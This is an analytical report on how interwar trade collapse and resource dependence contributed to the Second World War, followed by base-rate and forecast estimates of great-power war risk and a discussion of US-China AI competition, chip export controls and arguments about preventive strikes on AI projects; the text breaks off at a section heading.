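*Trade blocs and trade wars during the interwar period* (Jacks and Novy, 2019) reports that world exports, adjusted for inflation, grew by 82.5 per cent from 1921 to 1929, when they reached the highest level yet recorded. They fell by 49.1 per cent in the next three years, while world output fell by 10.1 per cent. By 1937 exports had risen 82 per cent from that low but were still about 7 per cent below their 1929 level.

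The quantity of goods shipped fell less than these values suggest, because prices collapsed. O'Rourke's *Two Great Trade Collapses*, using figures from his book with Ronald Findlay, reports that export volumes fell by 41.5 per cent in North America and 31.5 per cent in Europe from 1929 to 1932, but by only 4.5 per cent in the rest of the world. Poorer countries shipped almost as much as before but earned far less. In Malaya, the price of rubber in gold fell by 84 per cent in two years.

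Governments also raised trade barriers. Average tariffs in 32 countries rose from 14.5 per cent in 1928 to over 22.5 per cent in 1932, and many governments added import quotas and currency controls. Countries on the gold standard could not fight the slump by devaluing or printing money, so they restricted imports. Jacks and Novy find that most governments raised barriers against all countries, and few retaliated against particular ones.

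Falling incomes did more than these barriers to reduce trade. *When Britain Turned Inward* (De Bromhead, Fernihough and colleagues, 2019) covers British imports of 258 goods from 42 countries and attributes only about a quarter of their fall to protection. But trade policy explains over 70 per cent of the rise in the British Empire's share of those imports between 1930 and 1933, because Britain taxed foreign goods more heavily than goods from the empire.

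Other powers also traded more within their own empires or spheres of influence, as League of Nations figures show:

| Country and its bloc | Share of imports, 1929 | Share of imports, 1938 | Share of exports, 1929 | Share of exports, 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: the empire | 30.2% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 49.9% |
| France: colonies and mandates | 12.0% | 25.8% | 18.8% | 27.5% |
| Germany: south-eastern Europe and Latin America | 16.7% | 27.6% | 12.8% | 24.7% |
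| Italy: colonies and Ethiopia | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 23.3% |
| Japan: Korea, Formosa and China | 26.0% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 62.7% |

In 1935 the League of Nations economist Folke Hilgerdt warned that requiring trade to balance between each pair of countries could lead to conflict. Under the old system, a country could sell manufactured goods to Britain and spend the proceeds on raw materials from anywhere. Under the new system, an industrial state without colonies would find raw materials harder to buy and might try to dominate the places that produced them.

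But the blocs were partly a result of aggression. Japan's share rose after it seized Manchuria in 1931, and Italy's after it invaded Ethiopia in 1935. Jacks and Novy also find signs that trade ties within the British Commonwealth had been strengthening since 1920, well before the slump, although their estimates are too imprecise to confirm the trend.

### Bombers, tanks and petrol from coal

Most of the weapons of 1939 had existed in some form by 1918, but engineers had greatly improved them. Metal monoplanes flew more than twice as fast as the fighters of the First World War. Radios had become small enough to fit in a tank, so a commander could direct a column on the move. In 1927 the German chemical company IG Farben began making petrol from coal on a commercial scale.

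Aircraft made British leaders more cautious. In 1932 the politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the bomber would always get through. In 1937 British planners expected a German air attack to kill 600,000 people in 60 days. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. Fear of bombing was one reason Britain gave way to Germany over Czechoslovakia in 1938. A year later Britain had radar and modern fighters, and its leaders were more willing to fight.

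Tanks and aircraft also raised hopes of a quick victory. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) cites the political scientist John Mearsheimer's argument that a weaker state will attack if it finds a strategy for winning quickly, and his use of Germany as an example. The argument explains the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 better than the outbreak of war in 1939. In autumn 1939, many German generals doubted that they could defeat France, and they adopted the plan for a tank attack through the Ardennes only in February 1940. After France fell in six weeks, German planners expected to defeat the Soviet Union within months.

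Synthetic fuel could have made war less likely by reducing Germany's need to conquer oilfields, or more likely by making a British blockade less frightening. But it cost several times as much as imported petrol, and Germany never made enough.

### Japan from Manchuria to Pearl Harbor

Japan's search for self-sufficiency began long before the trade collapse. Many of its army officers believed that Germany had lost the First World War because it ran out of imported materials, and Japan was even more vulnerable. Its main export in 1920 was silk, according to an interview in ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*. *Japan Prepares for Total War* (Barnhart, 1987) describes an influential army study that concluded Japan had to control richer territory, such as China.

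By the eve of war, Japan produced only 16.7 per cent of the iron ore and 20.2 per cent of the crude oil it used, according to Bonfatti and O'Rourke's *Growth, Import Dependence, and War*. In 1936 the United States supplied two-thirds of Japan's oil, and Japanese steel mills used American scrap iron. Japan's oil consumption rose from about 21 million barrels in 1931 to over 32 million in 1941, according to CIMSEC.

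Okazaki and Okubo (2024), in *Japan’s economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s*, describe a cycle in which Japanese conquests led to Western sanctions, and sanctions to further conquests:

1. In September 1931 Japanese officers staged an explosion on a railway near Mukden, blamed it on the Chinese, and used it as a pretext to seize Manchuria. The League of Nations imposed no sanctions. A secret British study found that they would do little without American help and could lead to war.
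2. In 1933 Britain ended several trade treaties between its colonies and Japan. It wanted to protect its cotton industry, not to punish Japan, but the decision hurt Japanese exporters and increased hostility to Britain.
3. In July 1937 fighting near Beijing grew into a full-scale war with China. The war made Japan need more Western raw materials, not fewer.
4. The United States responded gradually. In 1938 it asked companies to stop selling Japan aircraft parts and bombs. In July 1940 it restricted exports of aviation fuel and the best scrap metal, and in September it added all iron and steel scrap. Japan then signed an alliance with Germany and Italy.
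5. In July 1941 Japan occupied southern Indochina, within reach of the oil of the Dutch East Indies. The United States froze Japanese assets on 25 July and cut off oil on 1 August. President Roosevelt had not intended a complete oil embargo, but the officials who carried out the policy made it one.
6. On 6 September Japanese leaders agreed to prepare for war if talks failed. They made the final decision on 1 December and attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

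Because of the embargo, Japan would have less oil the longer it waited to go to war. It held roughly 43 million barrels at the end of 1941, enough for about 16 months at that year's rate of use. The navy's chief of staff told the emperor that the reserves would last two years in peace and 18 months in war. Japanese naval planners also expected their fleet to fall from 70 per cent of the size of the American fleet in 1941 to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944, because Congress had approved a huge shipbuilding programme. Winter also favoured an attack, because the cold made a Soviet attack on Manchuria unlikely before spring.

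Morton notes in *Japan's Decision for War* that few decisions for war are as well documented as Japan's. Historians still disagree about what drove it. In Prologue Magazine, the historian Robert Butow rejects the claim that Roosevelt pushed Japan into war. He argues that the Japanese high command had its own goals, including capturing South-East Asia's resources, and that Roosevelt could not find a way to stop it. Japan could probably have bought oil again if it had withdrawn from Indochina and China, but its army refused to give up what it had fought for since 1937. The oil embargo therefore explains the timing of the attack much better than why Japan rejected a settlement.

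### Why Germany went to war in 1939

Germany also depended on imports for nearly all of its oil, rubber, copper and bauxite. It had to pay for them with foreign currency, which it earned by exporting. Rearmament used up steel and labour that could have gone into exports, so the faster Germany rearmed, the harder it became to pay for these imports.

By mid-1934 Germany's central bank had almost run out of gold and foreign currency. Under the New Plan of that year, the government decided which imports to allow and gave priority to arms. It also bartered with south-eastern Europe for food and ore to avoid spending foreign currency. The Four Year Plan of 1936 paid for synthetic fuel and rubber and the mining of low-grade domestic iron ore. Hitler wanted both the army and the economy ready for war within four years.

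In November 1937 Hitler told his commanders that states that depended on foreign trade were militarily weak, and that Germany should take farmland and raw materials in Europe. He wanted to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because he expected Germany's rivals to be catching up by then. Germany annexed Austria in 1938 and occupied the Czech lands in 1939, gaining coal, iron ore, factories and gold.

Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that Germany's lead was disappearing sooner than Hitler had expected. Military spending had risen from about 1 per cent of national output in 1933 to almost 20 per cent in 1938, and the economy could not support much more. In January 1939 the central bank's directors warned of inflation, and Hitler dismissed the bank's president. Steel shortages then forced cuts in ammunition production. Meanwhile Britain and France were rearming quickly, with help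 from American factories. Britain and Germany each built about 8,000 military aircraft in 1939, but in 1940 Britain built about 15,000 and Germany just over 10,000.

On 22 August 1939 Hitler told his generals that Germany could hold out economically for only a few more years. The next day Germany signed a pact with the Soviet Union, which removed the threat of a two-front war and would weaken any British blockade. In 1940 the Soviet Union supplied 34 per cent of Germany's imported oil and 74 per cent of its imported phosphates. German troops invaded Poland on 1 September, and Britain and France declared war two days later.

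This resembles the model of a declining state that attacks while it still can, but Germany caused much of its own decline. Britain and France rearmed because Germany had, so a German government willing to stop rearming could have slowed the arms race. Hitler also hoped that Britain and France would stay out of a war over Poland, and he postponed the invasion by several days after Britain signed an alliance with the Poles. Tooze's account explains why Hitler was willing to risk a general war in 1939, but not why he wanted to conquer Poland.

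Trade did not protect the Soviet Union either. Soviet grain and oil were still arriving in Germany when German armies attacked in June 1941. Hitler wanted to own these resources rather than depend on Stalin for them.

### Why a weaker, rising state might attack

Germany and Japan were much weaker than the United States but were catching up. Japan's economy grew from 15 per cent of America's in 1929 to 23 per cent in 1940, and Germany's from 31 per cent to 43 per cent by 1938. In the standard bargaining model, a rising state should wait until it is stronger.

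Bonfatti and O'Rourke argue that the threat of blockade can give an industrialising country a reason to fight early. As a country industrialises, it needs more imported raw materials. If a stronger navy can cut these off in wartime, the country may become weaker in war even as its economy grows. It may also attack a resource-rich region, even if it knows that this will bring the stronger power into the war. Japan's attack on South-East Asia fits this pattern closely.

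Monteiro and Debs focus on growth in peacetime. A dominant state can use its control of resources and markets to take much of what a weaker challenger produces, and it cannot credibly promise not to, so the challenger invests less. War becomes possible if the challenger would lose more from this missed growth than from fighting.

In their two-period model, the challenger spends kI on an investment I that produces π(I). In peace it keeps a share equal to p, its chance of winning a war, because the hegemon offers only enough to prevent one. It stops investing when pπ′(I) = k, where π′(I) is the return on one more unit. A state that had won a war would keep everything and continue until π′(I) = k. War occurs if:

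δ(S₁ − S₀) > (1 + δ)(c₁ + c₂)

Here S₁ is output minus investment costs after a war, S₀ is the same figure in peace, δ is the discount factor, and c₁ and c₂ are each state's war costs per period. The table gives an invented example with π(I) = 2√I, k = 1 and δ = 0.95, so S₁ = 1.

| Challenger's chance of winning | Net output in peace, as a share of S₁ | War occurs if its combined cost per period is below |
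|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 24% of S₁ |
| 50% | 75% | 12% of S₁ |
| 70% | 91% | 4% of S₁ |

A weaker challenger is more likely to fight, because it cannot use the threat of war to get better terms. In a longer version of the model, the hegemon can also restrict trade to keep the challenger's army weak, which makes peace harder to maintain. Strong trade institutions reduce the danger by making the hegemon lose more when it restricts trade. A large sphere of influence also reduces the danger by giving the challenger resources of its own.

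The theory fits Japan only in part. The United States kept selling Japan oil for almost ten years after the invasion of Manchuria, and it tightened restrictions as Japan conquered more territory. If the United States had wanted to hold back Japanese growth, it could have acted much sooner.

This explanation fits Germany less well. Monteiro and Debs use it to explain why Germany declared war on the United States in December 1941, more than two years after the war in Europe began. In April 1939 Roosevelt offered to discuss arms control and freer trade if Hitler promised not to attack a list of more than thirty countries. Monteiro and Debs reply that the United States could not have guaranteed good terms for ever. But Hitler had set out his plan for conquest in the east in a book he wrote in 1928, when American loans were still flowing into Germany. From 1921 to 1931 Germany received 27 billion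 marks in private American loans and paid 19.1 billion in reparations.

### Ideology, leaders and the defeat of 1918

Many countries suffered from the trade collapse without going to war for resources. Export volumes fell further in North America than in Europe. The United States, Britain and France had plenty of resources at home or in their empires, so their restraint is consistent with the economic theories. Sweden and Switzerland lacked such resources but were too weak to conquer anyone. A better comparison is with Germany and Japan themselves in the 1920s, when both depended heavily on imports but their governments mostly cooperated with the West.

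The slump helped change those governments. The Nazis won 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 37 per cent in July 1932, and about a third of German workers were unemployed when Hitler took office. The slump helps explain how he came to power, but his racial theories and plans for conquest predated it. O'Rourke agrees that the breakdown of trade cannot explain Hitler, although he thinks it made the world much more dangerous.

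Hitler's personal role was also unusually large. In his speech of 22 August 1939, he argued for acting soon because he had authority over the German people and someone might kill him. Several senior Nazis, including Hermann Göring, preferred to avoid war with Britain. In Japan no single leader mattered as much. Cabinets changed often, but the army and navy kept pressing for expansion.

Germany's defeat in 1918 gave Hitler a cause that many Germans supported. Germany lost about 13 per cent of its territory under the Treaty of Versailles, some of it to Poland, and could keep an army of no more than 100,000 men. But Hitler had overturned most of the treaty by 1938 without a war, and he wanted far more land than Germany had held in 1914. The defeat also cannot explain why Japan and Italy went to war, since both had been on the winning side in 1918.

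### Whether 1939 was a separate case

The First World War contributed to the Second. It left Germany with grievances, and German and Japanese officers learned from it to fear blockade. Eleven new states emerged from the Russian and Austro-Hungarian empires, and many became targets for their neighbours. The war also damaged the world economy for years. When Glick and Taylor include the years after wars end, the estimated cost of lost trade is three to four times as high as when they count only the war years.

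Yet a second general war was not inevitable. By the late 1920s trade was at a record level, Germany had joined the League of Nations, and the Nazis were a small party. It took the Great Depression and the decisions of particular leaders to reverse this. Japan and Italy also changed sides between the wars, which makes it harder to see 1914–45 as one long conflict. The most reasonable view is that the First World War made the Second much more likely, so the two are neither independent nor a single event.

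The trade boom before 1914 and the trade collapse before 1939 are not independent tests of whether trade leads to war, because some of what looks like the effect of collapsing trade in the 1930s was a delayed effect of the First World War.

Counting the two world wars as one reduces Levy's general wars since 1495 from ten to nine, and their rate from 1.9 to 1.7 per cent a year. The effect is larger for general wars since 1816, which fall from two to one, reducing the rate from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent. For all great-power wars since 1816, the number of separate outbreaks falls from seven to six, and the rate from 3.3 to 2.8 per cent.

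An estimate of the chance that a long peace will end should count only the war that began in 1914 and leave out the years from 1915 to 1945. That leaves one outbreak in 180 years, or about 0.6 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 3.1 per cent. Both world wars should still be counted when estimating how many general wars to expect over several centuries, because one war can lead to another.

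## From the historical record to a forecast

The counts of past wars give yearly rates from under 1 per cent to 12 per cent. A forecaster who starts from one of these rates has to decide how far the past still applies and whether the present is more dangerous than an average past year.

### Clare's estimate

In 2022 Stephen Clare, a researcher on great-power conflict, published an estimate of the risk of great-power war that combined two hypotheses, one that the risk has stayed constant and the other that it fell after 1945. Clare gave each hypothesis a weight, then adjusted the weights to account for the years of peace. Under the constant-risk hypothesis the risk is 2 per cent a year, the common estimate for general wars. Under the lower-risk hypothesis, Clare's results imply a risk of about 0.4 per cent a year.

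1. Before taking the peace since 1945 into account, Clare gives constant risk a probability of 65 per cent and lower risk 35 per cent.
2. The chance of 77 years without a war is 0.98^77, or 0.211, under constant risk and 0.996^77, or 0.734, under lower risk.
3. Multiplying each starting weight by the matching chance gives 0.65 × 0.211 = 0.137 and 0.35 × 0.734 = 0.257.
4. Dividing each result by their sum, 0.394, gives the new weights: 35 per cent for constant risk and 65 per cent for lower risk.
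5. Over the next 77 years, the chance of at least one war is 79 per cent under constant risk and 27 per cent under lower risk. The weighted average is 0.35 × 0.79 + 0.65 × 0.27, or about 45 per cent.

Steps 2 to 4 apply Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence.

Over ten years, an annual hazard of 0.4 per cent gives a 4 per cent chance of war, and one of 2 per cent gives 18 per cent. With Clare's weights, the average is about 9 per cent. Including the years without a great-power war up to the end of 2026 leaves the ten-year figure at 9 per cent and lowers the chance of a war by 2100 to 43 per cent.

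The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Version of the model | Weight on constant risk after the update | Chance of war in the next 77 years |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 35% | 45% |
| Starting weight on constant risk of 80% | 53% | 55% |
| Starting weight on constant risk of 40% | 16% | 35% |
| Lower-risk hazard of 0.2% a year | 31% | 35% |
| Lower-risk hazard of 1% a year | 46% | 65% |
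| Quiet years counted from 1954 | 38% | 46% |
| Korea counted as one war since 1945 | 73% | 65% |

The last two rows address an inconsistency in Clare, who dates the last great-power war to 1953 but counts the quiet years from 1945. Starting the count in 1954 leaves 69 quiet years and hardly changes the answer. But if Korea was a great-power war, the 77 years included one war. The chance of exactly one is 33 per cent under constant risk and 23 per cent under lower risk, so the record since 1945 would then support constant risk over lower risk.

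A forecaster could avoid the problem by counting only general wars, which is consistent with the 2 per cent rate and excludes Korea. The 45 per cent figure would then be the chance of a general war, and the chance of any great-power war would be higher.

Clare tried to choose the starting weights as if unaware of the long peace, but researchers developed many of the arguments for a lasting peace to explain the long peace itself. A forecaster who finds those arguments convincing because the peace has lasted, and then updates on the peace, counts the same evidence twice.

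### Adjusting for present conditions

Clare's model treats the coming years like any others. A forecaster who thinks they are more dangerous can multiply the hazard h by a factor m, so that the chance of war in T years becomes:

1 − (1 − mh)^T

*Composite model* (2026), a forecast on a personal website, starts from an annual risk of war of about 1 per cent and multiplies it by three to six, based on the investor Ray Dalio's theory that great powers rise and fall in a six-stage cycle. The starting risk alone would give a 21 per cent chance of war from 2027 to 2050. The multiplier raises this to between 52 and 77 per cent, so most of the forecast comes from the multiplier.

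The evidence for any particular multiplier is weak. Since 1816, great-power wars have started at a rate of 4.8 per cent a year after booms in trade and technology and 3.5 per cent in other years, which suggests a multiplier of about 1.4. But there were only nine wars, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.3 to 8.5. The ten-year chance of war in Clare's mixture would be 3 per cent at the lower limit and 48 per cent at the upper. Studies of trade between pairs of states give more precise estimates, but mostly for small disputes.

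The multiplier also has an upper limit. The historical rate already includes tense years, so the multipliers for all past years must average one. If conditions like today's held in a quarter of past years, the multiplier cannot be more than four, because at four every past war would have started in those years. A multiplier of six is possible only if such conditions held in at most a sixth of past years.

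Clare makes a milder adjustment in *Great power conflict*, an article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The 2022 model gives a 22 per cent chance of war by 2050. After considering Cold War near-misses, current tensions and other forecasts, Clare settles on about 30 per cent for a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. That is equivalent to a multiplier of about 1.4, although part of the increase may come from the broader definition of war.

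### Which past cases to use

The choice of reference class can matter more than any calculation that follows. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, but included only plausible candidates. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of 42 questions, or 12 per cent. If they had asked about all 200 or so states, the rate would have been about 1 per cent.

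To estimate the risk of war between the United States and China, a forecaster might start with Allison's 16 cases of a rising power that threatened a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war, or with the years since 1950, which had no war between nuclear-armed great powers. The present case belongs to both reference classes, but they suggest very different risks.

A record with no wars does not imply a risk of zero. Laplace's rule, a simple correction for small samples, adds one to the number of events and two to the number of trials. With no wars in the 77 years from 1950 to 2026, it gives a risk of 1/79, or about 1.3 per cent, for the next year. The same reasoning gives about 11 per cent for the next ten years, well below the 35 per cent implied by all great-power wars since 1816.

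One reply is to test how well each class would have predicted later periods. Levy's list has 55 great-power wars from 1495 to 1815. A forecaster in 1816 who extrapolated this rate would have expected about 36 more by 2026, but only nine began. That is a good reason to give the older centuries little weight.

Another reply is to give more weight to cases that resemble the present in ways that affect the decision to fight. Nuclear weapons change what leaders can expect from a war, so the nuclear era deserves the most weight even though it is short. Forecasters can also combine several reference classes, as Clare's mixture does, but they still have to choose how much weight to give each.

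### Few wars, and linked ones

Even if forecasters agree on a reference class, it contains few wars, and some of those wars helped cause others, so any rate estimated from it has a wide range of uncertainty.

Forecasts about pairs of states have the same problem. 80,000 Hours reports forecasts from June 2023 that put the chance of war before 2035 at 17 per cent for the United States and China and 19 per cent for China and India. If the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one of these wars would be 33 per cent. If a war between the United States and China always led to one between China and India, that chance would be only 19 per cent.

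Forecasters can partly deal with this by counting connected wars as one outbreak and giving wider ranges. They can also use crises, which are more common than wars. For example, if two rivals had a serious crisis every five years and one crisis in 20 led to war, the risk would be 1 per cent a year. This replaces a rate estimated from few wars with two estimates, how often crises occur and how likely a crisis is to lead to war. For nuclear powers, the second is the harder of the two to estimate. Nuclear-armed great powers have had several crises with each other and none led to war, so the record sets only a loose upper limit on that likelihood.

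### Why survivors may underestimate the risk

A war that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so anyone looking back at history will find that no such war has happened, whether the risk was high or low. This is an observation selection effect, which arises here because people can only observe a history that they survived.

Suppose that a share q of great-power wars would leave nobody to count the years. Among histories that still have observers after T years, the share without a great-power war is:

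[(1 − h)/(1 − qh)]^T

If q is zero, this is the ordinary formula. If q is one, every history with observers is peaceful, so a long peace gives no information about the hazard. The table shows how this would change Clare's result.

| Share of wars that leave no observers | Weight on constant risk | Chance of war in the next 77 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 45% |
| 10% | 38% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 53% |
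| 100% | 65% | 61% |

The correction is small unless most great-power wars would kill everyone. Clare estimates a 0.05 to 2 per cent chance that war will directly cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster in the next century. If the chance of war is 45 per cent, even the higher figure means that only about one war in 20 would be that destructive, and the correction would add less than one percentage point.

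Some philosophers reject the correction. A prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though a dead prisoner could not have wondered about it. In the same way, people may treat their own survival as evidence that the risk was low. Others reply that survivors should take their existence as given before weighing any other evidence.

Forecasters can also look at events that leave survivors. Wars before 1945 could not have killed everyone, so this effect does not distort the record of them. False alarms and limited clashes also leave people to count them, although forecasters must still judge how close each near-miss came to war.

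### What forecasters expect now

Metaculus is a website that combines probability forecasts from many people. Its forecast for *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* was 22 per cent in September 2026, down from 25 per cent in June, with about 3,300 forecasters. To count, a war must kill at least 10 million people and involve countries with more than 30 per cent of the world's economic output or more than half of the world's population. A country is involved if it suffers or causes at least 1,000 combat deaths, according to the rules reproduced in *When will World War Three start*.

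If the risk is constant, a 22 per cent chance by 2050 equals about 1.1 per cent a year, or 10 per cent over ten years, which is close to the 9 per cent from Clare's mixture. This agreement only modestly supports either figure, because many forecasters probably start from the same historical rates.

Another Metaculus question shows how much the wording matters. *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* (Barnett, 2020) defined such a war as one between any two of the ten countries that spend most on their armed forces. The 153 forecasters' median date was July 2035, but Metaculus resolved the question with a date of 21 April 2024, probably because of the war in Ukraine. Odessa Journal reports that Ukraine ranked eighth in military spending in 2023 and Russia was in the top three. Few historians would call Ukraine a great power, but a country like it could meet this definition by raising its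 military spending in response to an invasion.

A later Metaculus question defines great powers by economic output, population or a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council. In November 2025 the median forecast date for a war between them was April 2045, with a range from July 2035 to December 2069, but there were only 19 forecasters. Metaculus ranges normally cover the middle half of a forecast, so this one implies about a one-in-four chance of war by mid-2035. That chance is higher than the World War Three figure partly because the war need not kill 10 million people.

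Forecasts for particular pairs of countries are lower. In October 2025, 406 people gave a combined forecast of 10 per cent on the question *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (Stevens, 2021). Metaculus also gave a 2.5 per cent chance of active warfare between the United States and China before 2027.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, has published less on the subject. Its *What the "superforecasters" predict for major events in 2026* covers the war in Ukraine, American tariffs and elections, a spaceflight test and the Nobel Peace Prize, but not war between great powers. According to *Composite model*, Good Judgment's forecasters gave a 20 per cent chance that China invades Taiwan by 2030 and a 29 per cent chance of a blockade. Neither would be a great-power war unless the United States or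 another great power fought China.

### What experts expect

Surveys of experts sound more alarming. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) draws on a survey of 447 people from 72 countries, conducted in November and December 2025. More than 40 per cent expected another world war, described in the report as a "multifront conflict among great powers", within ten years. The figure in the previous survey was 40 per cent, according to Semafor's *Fears of global war grow among security experts* (2025).

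The 40 per cent is the share of experts who expected a world war, which can differ from the average chance they would give it. If 40 per cent of them put the chance at 60 per cent and the rest put it at 5 per cent, the average would be 27 per cent. If all of them put it at 45 per cent, possibly none would say they expected a war.

The respondents came from the Atlantic Council's own network. About half were American, and roughly three-quarters were men. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) also reports that only 22 per cent expected any state or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons in the same decade. At least 18 per cent must therefore have expected a world war in which nobody used a nuclear weapon.

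The gap between surveys and probability forecasts is also wide on Taiwan. Seventy per cent of the respondents thought that China would try to take the island by force within ten years, up from 50 per cent two years earlier. In mid-December 2025, the consensus forecast in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) was a 1 per cent chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months. If the risk stayed the same in every six-month period, the chance over ten years would be about 18 per cent. The experts surveyed may expect the danger to grow later in the decade, but they may also have agreed with the statement without working out what probability it implied.

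### How accurate such forecasts are

Forecasters have had some success predicting imminent wars. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Metaculus put the chance of an invasion that year at 65 per cent and the median forecaster put it at 79 per cent, according to *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine*. Russian troops had already gathered at the border, a warning that forecasters looking ten years ahead do not have.

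Tetlock and colleagues provide rare evidence on longer periods. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about nuclear proliferation and border changes 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Their Brier score is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

On proliferation, experts averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057, where lower is better. The experts also beat a formula that was given the actual rate at which countries would go nuclear. On borders, experts did no better than others, averaging 0.097 to their 0.092, and accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast as it did on proliferation when the forecast period lengthened. Borders are probably the closer comparison for war, because many border changes came through fighting.

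The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65 per cent of the answers were zero. That scale cannot distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 4 per cent one. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had happened before 2022, the experts' advantage disappeared. A good forecasting record can therefore depend partly on whether a disaster happened to occur.

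*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a larger tournament in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts spent four months forecasting long-term risks, including nuclear war, and trying to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. However, these questions covered at most three years, so the scores are weak evidence of who is right on risks that run to 2100.

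Checking forecasts of great-power war directly would take far longer. Each year without such a war raises the odds in favour of an annual hazard of 0.4 per cent over one of 2 per cent by only about 1.6 per cent. A forecaster who started with equal confidence in both would need about 185 such years to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower figure. A single war would shift the odds towards the higher figure by a factor of five.

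## What the record says about states developing advanced AI

Two nuclear-armed great powers, the United States and China, lead the development of advanced AI, so a forecaster has to ask whether the causes of past wars apply to them. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese and trail the American ones by some months.

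METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now manage up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. At that doubling rate, a state with a one-year lead would have models that could handle tasks about ten times as long as its rival's could (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

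World trade has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2008, so the years of rapid AI progress resemble neither the trade boom before 1914 nor the trade collapse before 1939.

### Trade and chips after the September summit

The United States and China still trade heavily, under a truce they reached in November 2025 after a trade war. The United States lowered its tariffs by ten percentage points and suspended higher ones for a year, while China agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

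Presidents Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. At the September summit they extended the truce by two months and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Trump ruled out slowing American AI development and said the United States led China by at least a year.

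The Xi-Trump summit left Taiwan and competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026) reports that Xi urged the United States to oppose Taiwanese independence, and that since visiting Beijing, Trump has held back an arms package for the island worth about $14 billion.

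In mid-November the American government tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. It already required licences to sell them to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, but those companies could rent computing power from data centres abroad. The new rule, described in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence to supply any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

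China threatened countermeasures. It supplies most of the world's rare earths and several other minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

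### Striking to stop a decisive lead

A state that expects to become much weaker may prefer to fight now, if power will shift far and fast enough and war will not destroy too much. The argument that this could happen over AI has four steps:

1. AI systems take over more of AI research, so a small lead grows quickly.
2. The leading state turns its better AI into military superiority, for example by finding its rival's submarines or disabling its command networks.
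3. It cannot credibly promise not to use that superiority.
4. The rival sees this coming and attacks or sabotages the project while it still can.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could use this danger to restrain each other. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model, then move to open attacks on power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. To limit escalation, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make clear how they would respond and build large data centres away from cities.

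The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which everyone would notice. A state that relied on sabotage would have to decide when a rival's research had gone too far, and then act first. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, criticised the proposal in 2025 partly because neither side could be sure when to strike or whether a strike would work.

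States have attacked weapons programmes before. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. A computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before the first Chinese test in 1964 but decided against it, and it had not attacked the Soviet programme in the 1940s. The record suggests that great powers rarely attack the weapons programme of a state that could seriously harm them in return.

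In a 2025 study, Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND considered a preventive war over AI possible but unlikely. Leaders would have to believe that a rival's AI would be extremely dangerous to them, that an attack would stop it or delay it for a long time, and that they could bear the consequences.

### What a strike would have to achieve

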